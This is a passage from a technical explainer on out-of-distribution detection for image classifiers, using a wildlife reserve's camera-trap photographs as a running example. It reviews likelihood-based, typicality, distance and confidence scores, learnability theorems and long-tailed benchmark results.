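A *nearest-neighbour* detector instead measures the distance from a new photograph to the closest training photographs. Diers and Pigorsch describe this as an indirect estimate of density, because neighbours are far away where examples are sparse. Both methods depend on the features the network has learned. Training a network to distinguish impala from servals encourages it to develop features for horns and spots, but not for wheels.

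### Likelihood

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the training inputs, so it can assign a likelihood to any new input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that such models can assign high likelihoods to inputs very different from their training data, although one would expect a model trained on animals, for example, to give trucks a low likelihood.

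They used Glow, a *normalizing flow*, a model that converts images into simple random noise by reversible steps and can calculate exact likelihoods. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

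A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new clothing pictures. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. Reversing the score doesn't fix it, because a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than new house numbers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) notes that the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 can fall below 0.1, far worse than guessing.

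Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the result by splitting the average into two parts:

average log-likelihood of new inputs = −KL(new inputs ‖ model) − entropy of new inputs

The KL term lowers the likelihood of inputs that differ from what the model learned, but the entropy term raises it for inputs that vary little among themselves. House numbers are much simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their low entropy can outweigh a large KL divergence and give them a higher likelihood.

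This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose that one training image in 1,000 is a black frame the developers forgot to remove, and that the rest are spread evenly over 10,000 different animal pictures. The black frame then has a probability of 0.1%, ten times that of any particular animal picture. If a camera's shutter jams and it sends only black frames, the model will assign each one a higher probability than any animal picture. In the formula, the black frames have a KL divergence of 10.0 bits and an entropy of zero, while ordinary images have a KL divergence of zero and an entropy of 13.3 bits.

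### Images that are too likely

In this example, 99.9% of ordinary images have a surprise (−log p) of 13.3 bits. A black frame has only 10 bits, which makes it suspiciously likely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). Their test raises an alarm if the average surprise of a batch of inputs is too far above or below the training average. They set the threshold by repeatedly sampling held-out ordinary data.

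Their explanation for the failures is that an input can have a high density without being *typical*, meaning the kind of input the distribution usually produces. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but there is so much more space further out that nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away. If the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, yet the distribution practically never produces it.

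The test detected the foreign images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but its success on the same two datasets varied greatly between generative models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out that the test misses foreign images that happen to have ordinary likelihoods.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that typicality also depends on what one measures. Samples from the bell curve lie far from the centre, but the average of each sample's 3,072 values is close to zero. The centre, where every value is zero, is therefore very unusual if one measures distance but normal if one measures the average.

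Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question the typicality account and attribute the failure to inaccurate models. If images of house numbers never occur in the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them a likelihood of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some models of another type give such outliers lower likelihoods, so the failure depends partly on the model.

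Poor fit seems the better explanation for the house numbers. But a better model would not always solve the problem, because some unusual inputs, such as the black frames, occasionally occur in the training data.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection. A density is an amount of probability per unit of something, such as brightness, so it changes when the unit changes. If an invertible function f converts x into new coordinates, the density becomes

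new density = old density ÷ |f′(x)|

In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x). Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it brings them together.

Suppose the reserve describes each photograph by a brightness x between 0 and 1, with a probability density of 2x. It could just as well record x² or x⁴, since anyone can recover x from either.

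| Recorded as | Density of a dark photograph (x = 0.1) | Density of a bright photograph (x = 0.9) | Which looks unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The dark one |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | The bright one |

Every row has the same photographs and the same information about them. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, there are always coordinates in which the density is the same everywhere, so the typicality test never raises an alarm either. Other coordinates can rank the inputs in any order. They conclude that a density-based detector relies on a hidden assumption about which coordinates are right, and that its developers should state that assumption.

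*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a two-dimensional example in which a change of variables leaves no anomalies to find in the low-density region. The argument applies only to continuous quantities. Relabelling separate outcomes, such as the 10,000 animal pictures, doesn't change their probabilities, but the black frame had a misleadingly high probability even in that case.

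### The ratio a detector needs

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary inputs and π the novelty rate. Then

odds that x is new = π ÷ (1 − π) × p(x | OOD) ÷ p(x)

Developers can get only the denominator, p(x), from the training data. To calculate the ratio, they also need p(x | OOD), the density of new inputs. Li and colleagues' central criticism of likelihood scores is that, in general, p(x) alone provides no information about the ratio. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

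Using only p(x) to detect new inputs amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Values spread evenly in x are not spread evenly in x⁴, which is why the ranking in the brightness example changed.

Li and colleagues illustrate the point with two bell curves. Ordinary inputs have a mean of 0 and new ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that ranks inputs by the true density of ordinary ones treats −2 and +2 as equally unusual, although nearly all inputs around +2 are new and nearly all around −2 are ordinary. Its AUROC is 0.86, whereas ranking by the ratio of the two densities gives 0.92. A model that wrongly places the ordinary inputs around −100 also reaches 0.92, better than the accurate model, because it ranks larger values as more unusual.

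Li and colleagues found the same effect with real images. They fitted a bell curve to the features of each class of ImageNet photographs, as the Mahalanobis method does. As they deliberately made the fit less accurate, detection of foreign classes steadily improved.

They also warn that p(x) reflects irrelevant details. If a collection contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will typically rate a dog about 100 times as unusual as a cat. This doesn't help to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

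### Supplying the other half

Some developers use a second model as a stand-in for p(x | OOD). This second model may be trained on distorted copies of the training images or on millions of unrelated images, or it may be an ordinary compression program such as PNG. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy term then cancels on average, because it appears in both likelihoods.

Suppose a general compression program such as PNG needs 2 bits for a black frame and 20 for an animal picture, while the model of the training data needs 10.0 and 13.3 bits. The model needs 8 bits more than PNG for the black frame and 6.7 fewer for the animal, so a detector using the difference would flag the black frame. The detector's accuracy depends on how well PNG substitutes for a general model of images. If PNG compresses trucks and animals about equally well, it adds little information for detecting trucks.

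*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other repairs and notes that they all still base the decision on one or a few numbers derived from the model's overall likelihood.

A recent repair adds random noise. Kim and Yoon first added noise only to the foreign images, which raises their entropy. The AUROC for house numbers approached 1 with quite weak noise. This is not a usable detector, because it requires knowing which images are foreign. The practical version uses a network already trained on a large image collection to compare each input with stored training examples. It adds more noise to less similar inputs, then calculates their likelihood. This put the likelihoods in the expected order across ten pairs of datasets.

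The method performed about as well when the generative model received only the noise, without the image. Kim and Yoon conclude that the image's content matters only through the amount of noise. The pretrained network must therefore be what detects unusual inputs, and a developer could use its similarity score directly.

### Testing the classifier's own signals

Li and colleagues similarly criticise confidence scores, which measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label is right, and distance scores, which measure whether an input's features are unusual. A new input can have ordinary features and a label the classifier is sure of, so both scores can miss it.

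In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost coincided with those of the cats. The task did not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is close to a worst case, because a classifier trained on dozens of species has to learn finer distinctions. The reserve's classifier could still have the same trouble with genets and servals.

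The researchers ran a more realistic test on four networks trained on ImageNet, using three collections of outliers: images of textures, iNaturalist images of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains object classes missing from the training set. They trained a simple classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of the outliers. They call it an *oracle* because it learns from labelled outliers of the kind it will meet, which a real detector never has. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from ordinary images.

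Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining errors as unavoidable for any detector that uses the same features. This is slightly too strong, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might make fewer errors. But a detector without access to the outliers would have trouble finding such a curved boundary.

The Mahalanobis detector did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because it counted features that don't help distinguish outliers from ordinary inputs. When the researchers used the outliers to choose the most useful combinations of features and kept only those, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one network, the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of the other two collections.

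Confidence scores also did poorly. Across 14 models and the same three collections, the average FPR@95 for the maximum softmax probability was 66.5%, so about two-thirds of the outliers were accepted as ordinary. The energy score and two similar scores averaged more than 60%. Some errors came from images that belong to the training distribution but show several objects, because several objects in one image make a classifier unsure. The AUROC for telling these images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Other errors came from confident mistakes by the classifier, and on pictures of striped textures every confidence score did about as well as guessing.

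Li and colleagues report similar failures for text. They took a language model trained on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, and tested it on another collection that uses image captions for the same task. At least 95% of the new pairs passed as ordinary. This failure is less worrying than labelling a truck as a serval, because the new pairs have the same possible answers and the model may well classify them correctly.

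### Remedies that help a little

Li and colleagues examined the most popular remedies:

- *Combining scores.* Adding the distance and confidence scores together helped some models detect textures, but it gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.
- *Measuring uncertainty about the model.* One can train several networks (an ensemble) or estimate a range of plausible parameters, and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues tested a version of the second approach that varied only the network's last layer. Detection got worse as the ordinary training data increased, because the plausible parameters became more alike. They argue that ensembles have the same weakness but did not test this.
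- *Adding outliers to training.* Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on noisy or otherwise altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
- *Adding a class for "anything else".* The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but often not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

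The drawback of outlier exposure matters to the reserve because its classifier needs to treat two kinds of unusual photographs differently. It should still label a serval in heavy rain "serval", but raise an alarm when it sees a truck. Training the classifier to be unsure about everything unfamiliar can make it worse at recognising the serval in the rain.

Larger models with more varied training help more. The table shows the share of outliers that were classed as ordinary (FPR@95) for three of the 14 models, with the highest logit as the score. ResNet-50 is a standard network trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on a large collection of captioned images, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of unlabelled images.

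| Model | Textures | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.4% | 80.4% |
| CLIP, large version | 44.1% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 34.4% | 44.8% |

All three did better on textures, which look quite unlike most ImageNet photographs, but missing a third of them is still a poor result for an easy case. An average over easy and hard outliers does understate how well detectors work on distant ones. The features have also improved. With DINOv2, the oracle's remaining error on ImageNet-OOD was only a little over 5%, though the best ordinary detector still did much worse than the oracle.

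Vision-language models such as CLIP can also supply the missing half of the ratio. They score how well a photograph matches any phrase, so the reserve could compare "a serval" with "a truck" or "an empty clearing" without collecting pictures of trucks. This adds information about new inputs, but only for the kinds that someone has thought to name. The CLIP results in the table show that the model's ordinary confidence is not enough.

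Varied training can also make it unclear which inputs count as new. Li and colleagues found a jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD for models first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which its images come. Those models had already seen the classes that were meant to be new. This is a flaw in a benchmark, but it is useful for a reserve's model to have already seen trucks.

### What the theorems forbid and allow

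Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing unless its developers assume something about the new inputs. Without such an assumption, those inputs could look exactly like the ones the detector rates as most ordinary.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask which assumptions would be enough to make detection *learnable*. They call detection learnable for a set of possible situations if some algorithm, trained only on ordinary inputs, approaches the lowest error its type of model allows as the training data grow. The same algorithm must do this in every situation in the set.

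If ordinary and new inputs can overlap, detection is not learnable. Suppose a detector is trained on photographs of servals, and half of all genet photographs look just like serval photographs. The detector should accept the ambiguous photographs if genets are rare, and flag them if genets are more common than servals. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that sees only those can't choose the right rule for both.

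Even if no input can be both ordinary and new, detection is still not learnable for many common models. This result covers models that have a finite *VC dimension*, can accept infinitely many different inputs, and could flag any given input. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way, and it is generally finite for neural networks of a fixed size. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a model can learn ordinary classification, but it does not guarantee that these models can learn detection.

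Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some situations, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, there is one known class, and the model is flexible enough to represent practically any rule. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result is little help in practice.

A more useful result applies when the ordinary data come from one of a finite number of known distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single rule does nearly as well as possible on both the ordinary inputs and every kind of new input under consideration. This condition could hold if the new inputs are trucks that always look different from the animals, but not if they are genets that look just like servals.

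Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic because they also consider a weaker guarantee, non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability means that a number of examples known in advance is enough for any distribution. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still reaches the desired accuracy and stops, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution.

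| What the developers can assume | Is a number fixed in advance enough? | Does some finite number suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| New and ordinary inputs never coincide | No | No |
| New inputs are always more than a known distance away | Yes, if the ordinary inputs lie within a region of known size | Yes |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Yes, if the ordinary inputs lie within a region of known size | Yes |
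| They never coincide, and the ordinary inputs fill a region without gaps or dents | No | No |
| The same, and the ordinary inputs are spread continuously over that region | No | Yes |

The two rows about regions without gaps or dents apply to inputs with at least two dimensions.

For the first row, suppose ordinary inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 that never equal one particular number, which only new inputs take. No finite sample is enough to identify that number. This example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable for simple types of model whenever a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, under the first assumption alone, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π), where π is the novelty rate. At a novelty rate of 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from never raising an alarm.

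A simple algorithm for the second row accepts an input only if it is within the known distance of a training example. It never accepts a new input, so its only errors are false alarms on ordinary inputs with no training example within that distance. The share of ordinary inputs that cause these false alarms is the distance-based missing mass described earlier.

Suppose a detector uses one feature with a range of 10 units, and new inputs are always more than 1 unit away from ordinary ones. If we divide the range into ten equal segments, one ordinary photograph in a segment shows that every input in that segment is ordinary. About 370 photographs are then enough to reduce the expected share of false alarms to 1%. With 20 such features, there would be at least 10^20 cells, and the same guarantee would require an impossible number of photographs. The method can still work if real photographs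 occupy only a few of those cells. This is one possible explanation for why detectors do better in practice than the general theorems suggest.

The gap must also exist in the features that the detector uses. When the network gave dogs and cats nearly the same features, a distance detector had no gap to use. The reserve can't check for a gap using its animal photographs alone. It would need some pictures of the trucks and genets it hopes to detect, and a detector that works for trucks may fail for genets. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude from their theorems that developers should design different algorithms for different situations and not expect one to work everywhere.

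## Telling rare inputs from out-of-distribution ones

Suppose that one in every 10,000 photographs at the reserve shows a pangolin. The chance that 10,000 independent photographs contain no pangolins is about 0.37, the same as for aardvarks in the sample of 1,000. If no pangolins live there, the chance is 1. A sample without pangolins is therefore only 2.7 times as likely if they are absent as if they are rare. A ranger who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still give a 27% chance that pangolins live there.

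Suppose a camera then photographs a pangolin, and the training photographs contain none. If pangolins already lived in the area when the developers collected the training data, the new photograph is a rare input. If they moved in afterwards, it is out-of-distribution. The training photographs can be identical in both cases, so a detector built from them alone will give the new photograph the same score. A larger sample can still miss rarer animals. With 30,000 photographs, the chance of missing the pangolin falls to 5%, but the chance of missing an animal that appears in one photograph in 100,000 is still 74%.

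Developers can separate the two kinds of input only by assuming something more:

- *Shared features.* A rare antelope looks like other antelopes and a truck doesn't, so a detector can accept whatever resembles the known animals. This fails for a genet that looks like a serval.
- *Known classes.* The developers list the classes that count as ordinary and have at least a few labelled examples of each. "Rare" then means a species like the serval, with ten photographs, and not one with none.
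- *Outlier examples.* The developers collect pictures of trucks and other foreign objects, and hope that future outliers will resemble them.

The experiments in this section all assume known classes, and most also use outlier examples. They test whether a detector can tell a class with few examples from a class with none, which is easier than the pangolin problem.

### When the difference matters

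The classifier should label a rare input if it can and refer an out-of-distribution one, such as a truck, to the ranger. It should also refer photographs of aardvarks, because it has no label for them. In practice, it should refer any photograph unless it has the right label and a fair chance of choosing it.

If the ranger looks at every flagged photograph, confusing servals with trucks only wastes time, but if software deletes flagged photographs, the confusion can destroy the records the ecologists most want. If a detector flags 50 of the reserve's 1,000 photographs, including eight of the ten servals, its false-alarm rate is 5% overall but 80% for servals.

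Medical researchers differ on whether rare conditions should count as out-of-distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, describe how Roy and colleagues, working on skin conditions, treated every common condition as in-distribution and every rare one as out-of-distribution. That makes sense if the classifier can't diagnose the rare conditions. By contrast, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want a skin-cancer system to distinguish known rare lesions from unknown ones. *MARVEL* (2026), which also concerns medical images, criticises existing detectors for confusing a lack of data with real unfamiliarity. It also describes an earlier method that used rare classes as stand-ins for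 outliers during training, which teaches a model to confuse the two.

### Detectors trained on uneven data

A dataset is *long-tailed* if a few large classes (*head classes*) dominate it and many others (*tail classes*) are small. Wang and colleagues were the first to show systematically that long-tailed training data make detectors worse. They trained each of six detection methods on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on a long-tailed version with 100 times as many aeroplanes as trucks. They then tested the detectors on six collections of outliers, including textures, house numbers, and indoor and outdoor scenes.

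The table shows three of the methods. A false alarm here is an ordinary image that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. Wang and colleagues call the rate of false alarms FPR95, but it is the reverse of the FPR@95 defined earlier, which is the share of outliers that the detector misses.

| Method | AUROC, even data | AUROC, long-tailed data | False alarms, even data | False alarms, long-tailed data |
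|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.859 | 0.723 | 52.5% | 66.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.967 | 0.899 | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| Extra class for outliers | 0.969 | 0.929 | 15.0% | 29.0% |

All six methods got worse, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell by 18 to 35 percentage points. Uneven class sizes may not explain the whole decline. The long-tailed version was made by removing images and has only about a quarter as many in total, and a detector trained on fewer images would probably do worse even if the classes were equal in size.

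In a plot of the network's features after outlier exposure on the long-tailed data, test images of horses and ships, two of the tail classes, overlapped heavily with the outliers. Images of aeroplanes, cars and birds did not. After training on the even data, all ten classes were well separated from the outliers.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PASCL, adds a training goal for tail classes only. It pulls the features of images from the same tail class together and pushes them away from those of other tail classes and example outliers. They left out the head classes because those were already easy to separate and would have dominated the training. They also give the network second copies of its classification layer and its normalisation layers, which rescale signals throughout the network. They adjust these copies on ordinary images only and use them for classification.

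PASCL mainly improved classification. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, its accuracy on the tail classes was 36.3%, up from 20.9% with outlier exposure, while accuracy on the head classes barely changed. The false-alarm rate fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%, so at that threshold the detector still flagged seven out of eight ordinary images, too many to be of practical use.

### Why outlier exposure and logit adjustment conflict

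Outlier exposure also trains the network on example outliers, using an added loss term that is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With 20 species, the target is 5% for each. An unusual photograph of a serval may have features similar to those of the outliers, so the network tends to spread its probability evenly for that photograph too. The detector then flags the photograph because the network's confidence is low.

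Shin and Chung (2024), in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*, trace the effect to the weights that produce each class's logit. For the serval's weights, if p is the probability the network gives to "serval", each training image contributes its features multiplied by

- p − 1, if it shows a serval;
- p, if it shows another animal;
- λ × (p − 1/20), if it is an outlier, where λ is the importance given to outliers.

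Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the sum. Suppose each step uses 100 ordinary photographs and 100 outliers. About 60 of the ordinary ones show impala, but only one shows a serval, so the 100 outliers oppose the effect of a single photograph. Shin and Chung measured both effects in a real network and found that, early in training, outliers affected the weights of the three rarest classes more than ordinary images did. Their derivation holds the features fixed, so it explains only the last layer.

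Logit adjustment works against outlier exposure. As described earlier, it requires the serval's logit to exceed the impala's by an extra 4.1 on serval photographs, which makes the network more likely to predict a rare class. It could also make the network more confident that an outlier with a few spots is a serval, while outlier exposure trains the network to spread its prediction evenly across the classes for such an image.

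Shin and Chung compared the combinations on long-tailed CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as outliers. The "rarest third" is the third of the classes with the fewest training images.

| Training | Confidence, rarest third | Confidence, outliers | False alarms, all classes | False alarms, rarest third | Accuracy, rarest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 87.0% | 61.5% | 80.2% | 51.3% |
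| Outlier exposure | 46.6% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Logit adjustment | 89.5% | 81.7% | 52.6% | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Both | 46.6% | 10.9% | 17.9% | 28.5% | 57.9% |
| PASCL | 48.8% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% | 62.8% |
| Feature length (their method) | 77.8% | 15.4% | 10.9% | 15.3% | 66.9% |

Outlier exposure brought confidence on the outliers down almost to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but it also halved confidence on the rarest classes. When Shin and Chung added outlier exposure to logit adjustment, accuracy on the rarest classes fell by 6.3 points. When they added logit adjustment to outlier exposure, false alarms on those classes rose by 2.8 points.

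The conflict appears only when the two methods are combined. Compared with ordinary training, outlier exposure alone cut false alarms on the rarest classes by two-thirds and raised accuracy on them. Logit adjustment alone also improved detection. The conflict is therefore no reason for a reserve with rare species to avoid either method, although combining them did not give the full benefit of each.

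Shin and Chung avoid most of the conflict by using different signals for the two tasks. Their detector uses the length of the feature vector instead of confidence. Their network's last layer only takes weighted sums of the features, so multiplying all the features by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest. The network can therefore learn long feature vectors for ordinary images without changing its classifications.

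During training, they reward long vectors for ordinary images and use logit adjustment for classification. The outliers also pass through the network, but they have no loss of their own and affect only the running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. As a result, ordinary images activate about 66% of the units in the last layer before classification, while images of house numbers activate about 4%.

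On long-tailed ImageNet, this method had an AUROC of 0.756 and a false-alarm rate of 78.2%, compared with 0.682 and 87.6% for PASCL in the same tests. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, an earlier method detected outliers better, with an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.751. Separating the signals helps, but false alarms were still common on the larger datasets.

### Outliers that pass as common classes

Detectors can mistake outliers for common classes, as well as mistaking rare classes for outliers. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found both mistakes in three detectors trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10. The in-distribution images that the detectors flagged came mostly from tail classes, and the classifier had assigned most of the outliers they accepted to head classes. At the reserve, the false alarms would include servals, and the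 misses would include trucks labelled "impala". Liu and colleagues suggest that these mistakes occur because head classes take up too much of the feature space and tail classes too little.

They derive a correction factor for the detector's probability that an image is ordinary. In its simplest form, it is

β = (1/K) × Σ (p ÷ training frequency)

where K is the number of classes, p is the classifier's probability for a class, and the sum runs over all classes. With 20 species, a photograph that the classifier is sure shows a serval has β = 1 ÷ (20 × 0.01), or 5. For an impala, β is 1 ÷ (20 × 0.60), or 0.083. If the detector gives a serval photograph a 0.15 probability of being ordinary, the correction raises it to 0.75. If it gives a truck labelled "impala" a probability of 0.60, the correction lowers it to 0.05.

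Both changes are in the right direction, but the same factor would cut the probability for a clear impala from 0.99 to 0.08. Liu and colleagues' full formula avoids this with a further factor for each class and image, which the network has to learn. Their experiments confirm that this factor is needed, since AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.922 with the learned factor but fell to 0.898 with a constant in its place.

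Adding the full correction to PASCL's training lowered the false-alarm rate from 33.4% to 28.7% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and from 87.5% to 74.4% on long-tailed ImageNet. (Liu and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted, but they reprint Wang and colleagues' figures beside their own, so the numbers are probably false-alarm rates.) The rate fell only slightly for outliers that resemble the training classes, from 57.3% to 55.5% with CIFAR-100 images.

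The correction is meant to give the probability that would be right if all species were equally common. They aren't equally common at the reserve, so the corrected number isn't a good estimate of how likely a given photograph is to be ordinary there. A reserve that only wants fewer false alarms on servals could instead set a more lenient threshold for photographs that the classifier labels "serval", but it would then accept more outliers that look like servals.

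### Newer methods and what they assume

He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to make up for the missing tail examples. Their method, PATT, assumes that the features of each class cluster around one direction in a bell-like shape called a von Mises–Fisher distribution. It estimates that shape for each class and trains as if it had drawn an unlimited number of examples from it. After training, it gives more weight to the features that matter for tail classes. But if ten serval photographs all show the animal from the side, the estimated cluster may not cover servals seen from behind, and drawing more examples from that cluster would not help. PATT also needs a collection of example outliers.

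Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, choose their example outliers more carefully, sorting them into ones the network tends to mistake for head classes, ones it tends to mistake for tail classes, and ones in between. The first three-quarters of training uses a mixture, and the rest uses only the in-between outliers. They also vary how strongly training pulls and pushes each class's features, depending on the size of the class. The method needs an outlier collection large and varied enough to contain all three kinds.

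Udayangani and colleagues compare images with one another instead of judging each separately. They extract features with a network already trained on a large image collection, then link each image to the ones with the most similar features. A second network then adjusts each image's features using those of its neighbours.

The table compares these methods with PASCL. AUROC and the false-alarm rate are averages over six outlier collections for the two CIFAR datasets and come from a single collection for ImageNet. The paper by Udayangani and colleagues has the same mismatch as the one by Liu and colleagues between the definition of FPR95 and the reprinted figures.

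| Long-tailed dataset | Method | AUROC | False alarms | Tail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PASCL | 0.910 | 33.4% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PATT | 0.916 | 29.9% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Refined separate classes | 0.935 | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linked images | 0.974 | 10.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PASCL | 0.733 | 67.4% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | PATT | 0.763 | 62.9% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Refined separate classes | 0.761 | 62.9% | 22.9% |
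| CIFAR-100 | Linked images | 0.851 | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet | PASCL | 0.680 | 87.5% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet | PATT | 0.741 | 80.6% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet | Refined separate classes | 0.789 | 73.0% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet | Linked images | 0.748 | 82.4% | 38.3% |

The tail accuracies are only roughly comparable, because the papers use different cutoffs between head and tail classes and retraining the older methods gave different results. For outlier exposure on long-tailed ImageNet, Shin and Chung report 10.1% accuracy on the rarest classes, Wang and colleagues report 20.9% on tail classes, and Feng and colleagues report 27.3%. These differences are larger than most of those between methods in the table.

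The linked-image method's large lead on the CIFAR datasets depends on its starting network. When Udayangani and colleagues used a network trained from scratch, linking the images lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.898 to 0.843. With the pretrained network, linking raised AUROC from 0.914 to 0.963, and further adjusting the network to the new data raised it to 0.974. A network pretrained on a large, varied collection has probably already learned much of what distinguishes horses from ships, so a class with few examples in the new data is less unfamiliar to it than the number of examples suggests. A reserve can also start from a pretrained network, so it may benefit too, but these results are weaker evidence that linking images solves the problem by itself.

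The method also scores test images in batches, so an image's result depends on the other images in its batch. The test batches contained both ordinary images and outliers. A single truck among hundreds of animals would have few other trucks to link to, so the method might do worse there.

Some of the apparent need for special training may come from poor distance scores. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, trained a plain classifier with logit adjustment and no example outliers. With the usual Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC was 0.465 on long-tailed CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing. They found two causes:

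- Feature vectors were longer for rare classes than for common ones, by 13% to 49% in the networks they plotted. The distance therefore partly measured how common a class was.
- The distance needs an estimate of how the features vary within each class. Ten photographs can vary in at most nine independent directions, but a network may use 512 features, so the estimate for a rare class says nothing about the other 503.

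Peng and colleagues scale every feature vector to the same length. They compute a separate average for each class but estimate the variation from all classes together. This changes the detector but not the network. AUROC rose to 0.857 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.504 to 0.784 on CIFAR-100. The best result they found for any network on CIFAR-100 was 0.826, from a version of PATT trained without outliers.

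The simple approach did badly on a harder test, with 100 ImageNet classes as the ordinary data and other ImageNet classes as outliers. The plain classifier scored only 0.635 even with the corrected distance, while a network trained with PASCL scored 0.883. For a reserve worried about trucks, the corrected distance is an easy first thing to try, but new species that resemble known ones may require better features.

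### What the benchmarks leave out

In these benchmarks, an image is out-of-distribution if its class is not one of the training classes. This rule has been hard to apply. Wang and colleagues point out that several older outlier collections contained images of the training classes. A detector that correctly accepted those images would have lost points. Wang and colleagues use a revised benchmark that sorts each image by what it shows.

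The average results also depend on which outliers the researchers choose. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, PATT's false-alarm rate was 5.7% with house numbers as outliers and 51.1% with CIFAR-100 images. For the linked-image method, the two rates were 0.7% and 35.3%. Adding another easy collection to the six would therefore improve every average, even if the detectors stayed the same. House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but CIFAR-100 contains other kinds of both, so it is a better guide to how a detector would handle genets.

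The example outliers used in training are also hand-picked. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues drew the training and test outliers at random from the same larger collection. Their classes don't overlap, but the shared source probably makes the test outliers easier to detect than an unforeseen object would be. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary their method learns could fail on unforeseen outliers.

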